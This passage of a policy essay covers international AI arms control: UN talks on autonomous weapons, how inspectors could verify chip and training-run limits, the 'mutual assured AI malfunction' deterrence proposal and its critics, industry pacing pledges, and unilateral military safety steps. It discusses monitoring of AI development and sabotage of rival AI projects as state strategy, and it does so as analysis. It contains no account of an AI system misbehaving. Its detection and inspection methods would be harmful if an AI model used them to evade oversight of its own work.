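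Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for this. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats who spoke to The Guardian accused Russia of deliberate delay but described the Americans as looking for a compromise. The same report adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China was among the countries willing to support a new protocol. This position carried little risk for China as long as Russia was certain to object, but it is evidence against the claim that China would reject any limit.

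Russia argued at the preparatory meeting that existing law covers these weapons, that states should choose their own methods of control, and that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. The legal argument has some merit, since attacking civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. But a commander can obey the law only if he can predict what the weapon will do, and existing treaties do not specify how reliable its software must be. Some autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians, but showing this would require test results.

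Supporters of a treaty have a precedent in a protocol to the same convention that prohibited blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2026). That ban, adopted in 1995, was easier to reach because it covered a weapon with one narrow purpose on which few armies depended. Autonomous guidance has many purposes, and it is most attractive where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently are already in use in some wars, though not yet widely.

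In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. States that want binding rules could write their own treaty outside the convention, as campaigners and sympathetic governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines, without the United States, Russia or China. The landmine treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks and made the mines harder to sell. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian invasion. A treaty without the main military powers can change what most armies consider normal, but it is least likely to hold for members that border a power outside it.

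### What inspectors could see

If states don't trust each other to keep to a limit, they need a way to verify it. Inspectors would have to find out how many AI chips a country has, where they are, what they are used for, and which weapons run the resulting software. Each step is harder than the one before, and the later ones expose more secrets.

| What inspectors examine | What they could establish | What they could miss | What a rival might learn |
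|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a country made or bought | Smuggled chips and secret factories | The size of its computing industry |
| Data centres | Location, power supply and approximate capacity | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are running | Targets for sabotage |
| Tests | How a system behaved in the trials they watched | Behaviour that the trials did not provoke, or a later version | Its weaknesses and how to exploit them |
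| Deployed weapons | Number, sensors, range and whether a control link exists | Whether the software waits for a person in combat | How to jam or deceive them |

The biggest data centres are hard to hide. If each advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts. A site like that has power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A Chinese company is now allowed to rent up to about 750 such chips abroad without an American licence. Those chips need about one megawatt and would fit unnoticed into an ordinary data centre. So inspectors could probably police a ban on the largest training runs, but probably not a ban on adapting an existing model to choose targets.

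Locating a data center does not reveal what its computers are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips, match their fingerprints to the record and repeat small parts of the training to confirm the record was accurate.

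Inspectors need to check only a small random sample of a country's declared chips. If 1 percent of the declared chips had been used in a forbidden training run, the chance that a sample of 300 would include none of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the violation, whether the country had 100,000 chips or a million. This works only if the sample can include every chip. A government that used undeclared chips for its forbidden run would pass every inspection, so inspectors must first count all the country's chips.

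Limits on weapons are harder to verify. An inspector cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether it needs its pilot's approval to attack, because the same camera, processor and radio can serve either design. Even if the inspector reads the code and finds that it requires approval, engineers can replace it afterwards. Letting an inspector read the code would also show a rival how the drone recognises targets, and therefore how to fool it.

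Some arms control treaties have protected secrets of this kind. Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. An equivalent for AI might be a sealed log. Each weapon would record when a person approved an attack, and its owner would give the other side only a cryptographic fingerprint of the log. If someone later alleged an unlawful strike, the owner could open that part of the log, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed it. The fingerprint would not prove that the log was complete, that every weapon kept one, or that the person who approved an attack had looked at the target.

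The Soviet Union's secret breach of the bioweapons ban shows why governments dismiss promises that aren't backed by inspections. But a limit needs only enough verification to reveal cheating before it becomes dangerous. A state can tolerate undetected breaches of a rule about drone settings, because it can quickly copy a rival's settings and none would decide a war between nuclear powers. It would need stricter verification to guard against a secret project that might disarm it.

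### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that states need a treaty to prevent such a project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that any state trying to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then use hidden cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then openly attack power stations or computer networks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by making the attempt.

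*Superintelligence Strategy* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) largely as a description of the situation AI powers are already in, because the means of sabotage exist and a state that feared for its survival would use them. The paper also suggests that governments could make this situation less dangerous by telling each other which acts would bring which response, building large data centres away from cities, and agreeing on inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary ones.

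For the threat to work, a state must detect a bid for dominance in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold questioned whether states could do so. He argued that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can produce a sudden advance without any change in either. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that spies can watch a large project's people as well as its buildings, and that governments can concentrate on one warning sign, a programme in which AI does nearly all the research on its own successors. That narrows the search, but the sign is getting less distinctive. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research and development work, under human supervision. Nobody has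 settled what share should count as a bid for dominance.

False alarms are a further difficulty. As an invented example, suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that a state's spies correctly flag 90 percent of those but wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. Of every 100 projects, they will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the alarms are false. As long as real bids are rare, even a state with good intelligence will often suspect the wrong project.

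Attribution is another problem for deterrence by sabotage, which depends on the other side knowing that sabotage will follow. The mildest forms of sabotage work best if the victim doesn't notice them. Stuxnet, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and for some time the damage looked like mechanical faults, until researchers exposed the program in 2010. A secret attack like that delays a project without warning anyone. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for its own engineers' mistake. A third country could also attack both sides and let each suspect the other.

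The proposal is least convincing on escalation. Critics at RAND have objected to the nuclear analogy. Mutual assured destruction uses the threat of retaliation to deter attack, so peace continues as long as nobody acts. Under MAIM, a state that believes its rival is getting ahead must attack first, in peacetime, over something the rival has not yet built. The milder steps on the escalation ladder may only delay a determined government, and the harsh ones mean bombing a nuclear power. The United States and China might each doubt that the other would take that risk.

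Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that the danger comes from the race itself, because a government that thought it was months from permanent defeat would consider an attack even if no one had published a theory about it. They can add that agreed warnings are better than improvised ones. This is a good argument for discussing red lines, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI power might likewise respond to sabotage by dispersing and burying its computers, which would make its next project harder to detect.

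MAIM and verification therefore both need large AI projects to stay visible. Inspections would give a rival information it could use for sabotage, but if they reassured the rival, they would also make sabotage less likely. Neither approach has much bearing on the drones and targeting software already in service, which no state would start a war to stop.

### Slowing the companies together

The few companies that build the most capable models could slow the race without a treaty if they all acted together. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was one attempt to bring that about. Such letters put pressure on companies but do not bind them, and they do not change what existing military contracts allow.

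Dario Amodei made more specific proposals in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the companies should pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

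Each company can admit evaluators on its own, but an agreement to slow down together faces obstacles under competition law. A shared delay longer than the American lead would also let any Chinese developers who carried on move ahead. CBS News reports that Trump put the lead at a year or more, while Epoch AI estimated in January that it averaged seven months. Amodei's second step therefore probably needs help from the US government, and it can last only for a limited time without his third.

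On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a weak accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, he promised never to stifle AI.

None of the three restricts what an army does with a model. Evaluators and auditors inside a company can test the general model behind a military version, and may find faults that matter in both. But they would need security clearances to see how the Pentagon had adapted it, what data it used or how often officers accepted its advice. A company can satisfy both the accord and Hegseth's demand for any lawful use, because the accord concerns the companies' own controls and the demand concerns what the customer may do after delivery.

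A slower pace could still affect military work indirectly. The Pentagon wants each new model within 30 days of its public release, so if companies spent three more months testing, the armed forces would get a better-tested model three months later. But the Pentagon could ask for early access to avoid the wait, and soldiers might then use a model that its maker still considered unfit for the public.

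### What a state can do alone

Some precautions make sense even if no rival copies them. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety measures. A useful test of any measure is whether the state would regret taking it if its rival did nothing in return.

Better testing is usually worth the money and time it takes. Hegseth estimated that shrinking the Pentagon's operational testing office would save $300 million a year. Restoring the office to its former size would forgo that saving, which is about 0.03 percent of a defence budget of around $1 trillion. The delay from testing matters more than the money, but involving testers from the start, as GAO recommends, would limit it.

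Commanders could also limit the number of targets to what their staff can check. If a proper check takes ten minutes, ten officers can complete 480 in an eight-hour shift. A commander who wanted 1,000 would have to find more staff or sign for the 520 left unchecked. This could slow an opening attack, and if the enemy's launchers were about to fire, people might die because of the delay. Delay does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, and checking can prevent a missile from being wasted on a school.

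Incident reporting would be even easier to set up. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, the US space agency, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The reports let investigators learn from errors that did no harm. Armed forces could do the same for AI, for example when an operator notices that software has proposed a hospital as a target. They have good reason to keep the reports secret, because an enemy could exploit a drone's known weaknesses. But commands can still warn one another through a classified system, and allies who use the same software could share the warnings.

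A government that can still get its orders through after a cyberattack has less need to act before one, so protecting its command network makes it safer without threatening anyone. Secure communication between rivals also helps. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a hotline the following year. The American and Chinese defence ministries already have one, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call. The new channel for AI incidents will need people on duty who have authority to explain what their software has done, and regular drills so that a call does not itself cause alarm.

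A state can give up something it doesn't need in the hope that its rival will follow. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. There was no treaty and no inspection, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. The United States had lost little, because its commanders had hardly any use left for those weapons. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be a law against letting software launch nuclear weapons. An offer to stop developing software that hunts the other side's missile submarines would do more to reassure a rival, but the state would be giving up more, and few governments would make the offer without some way to check that the rival was reciprocating.
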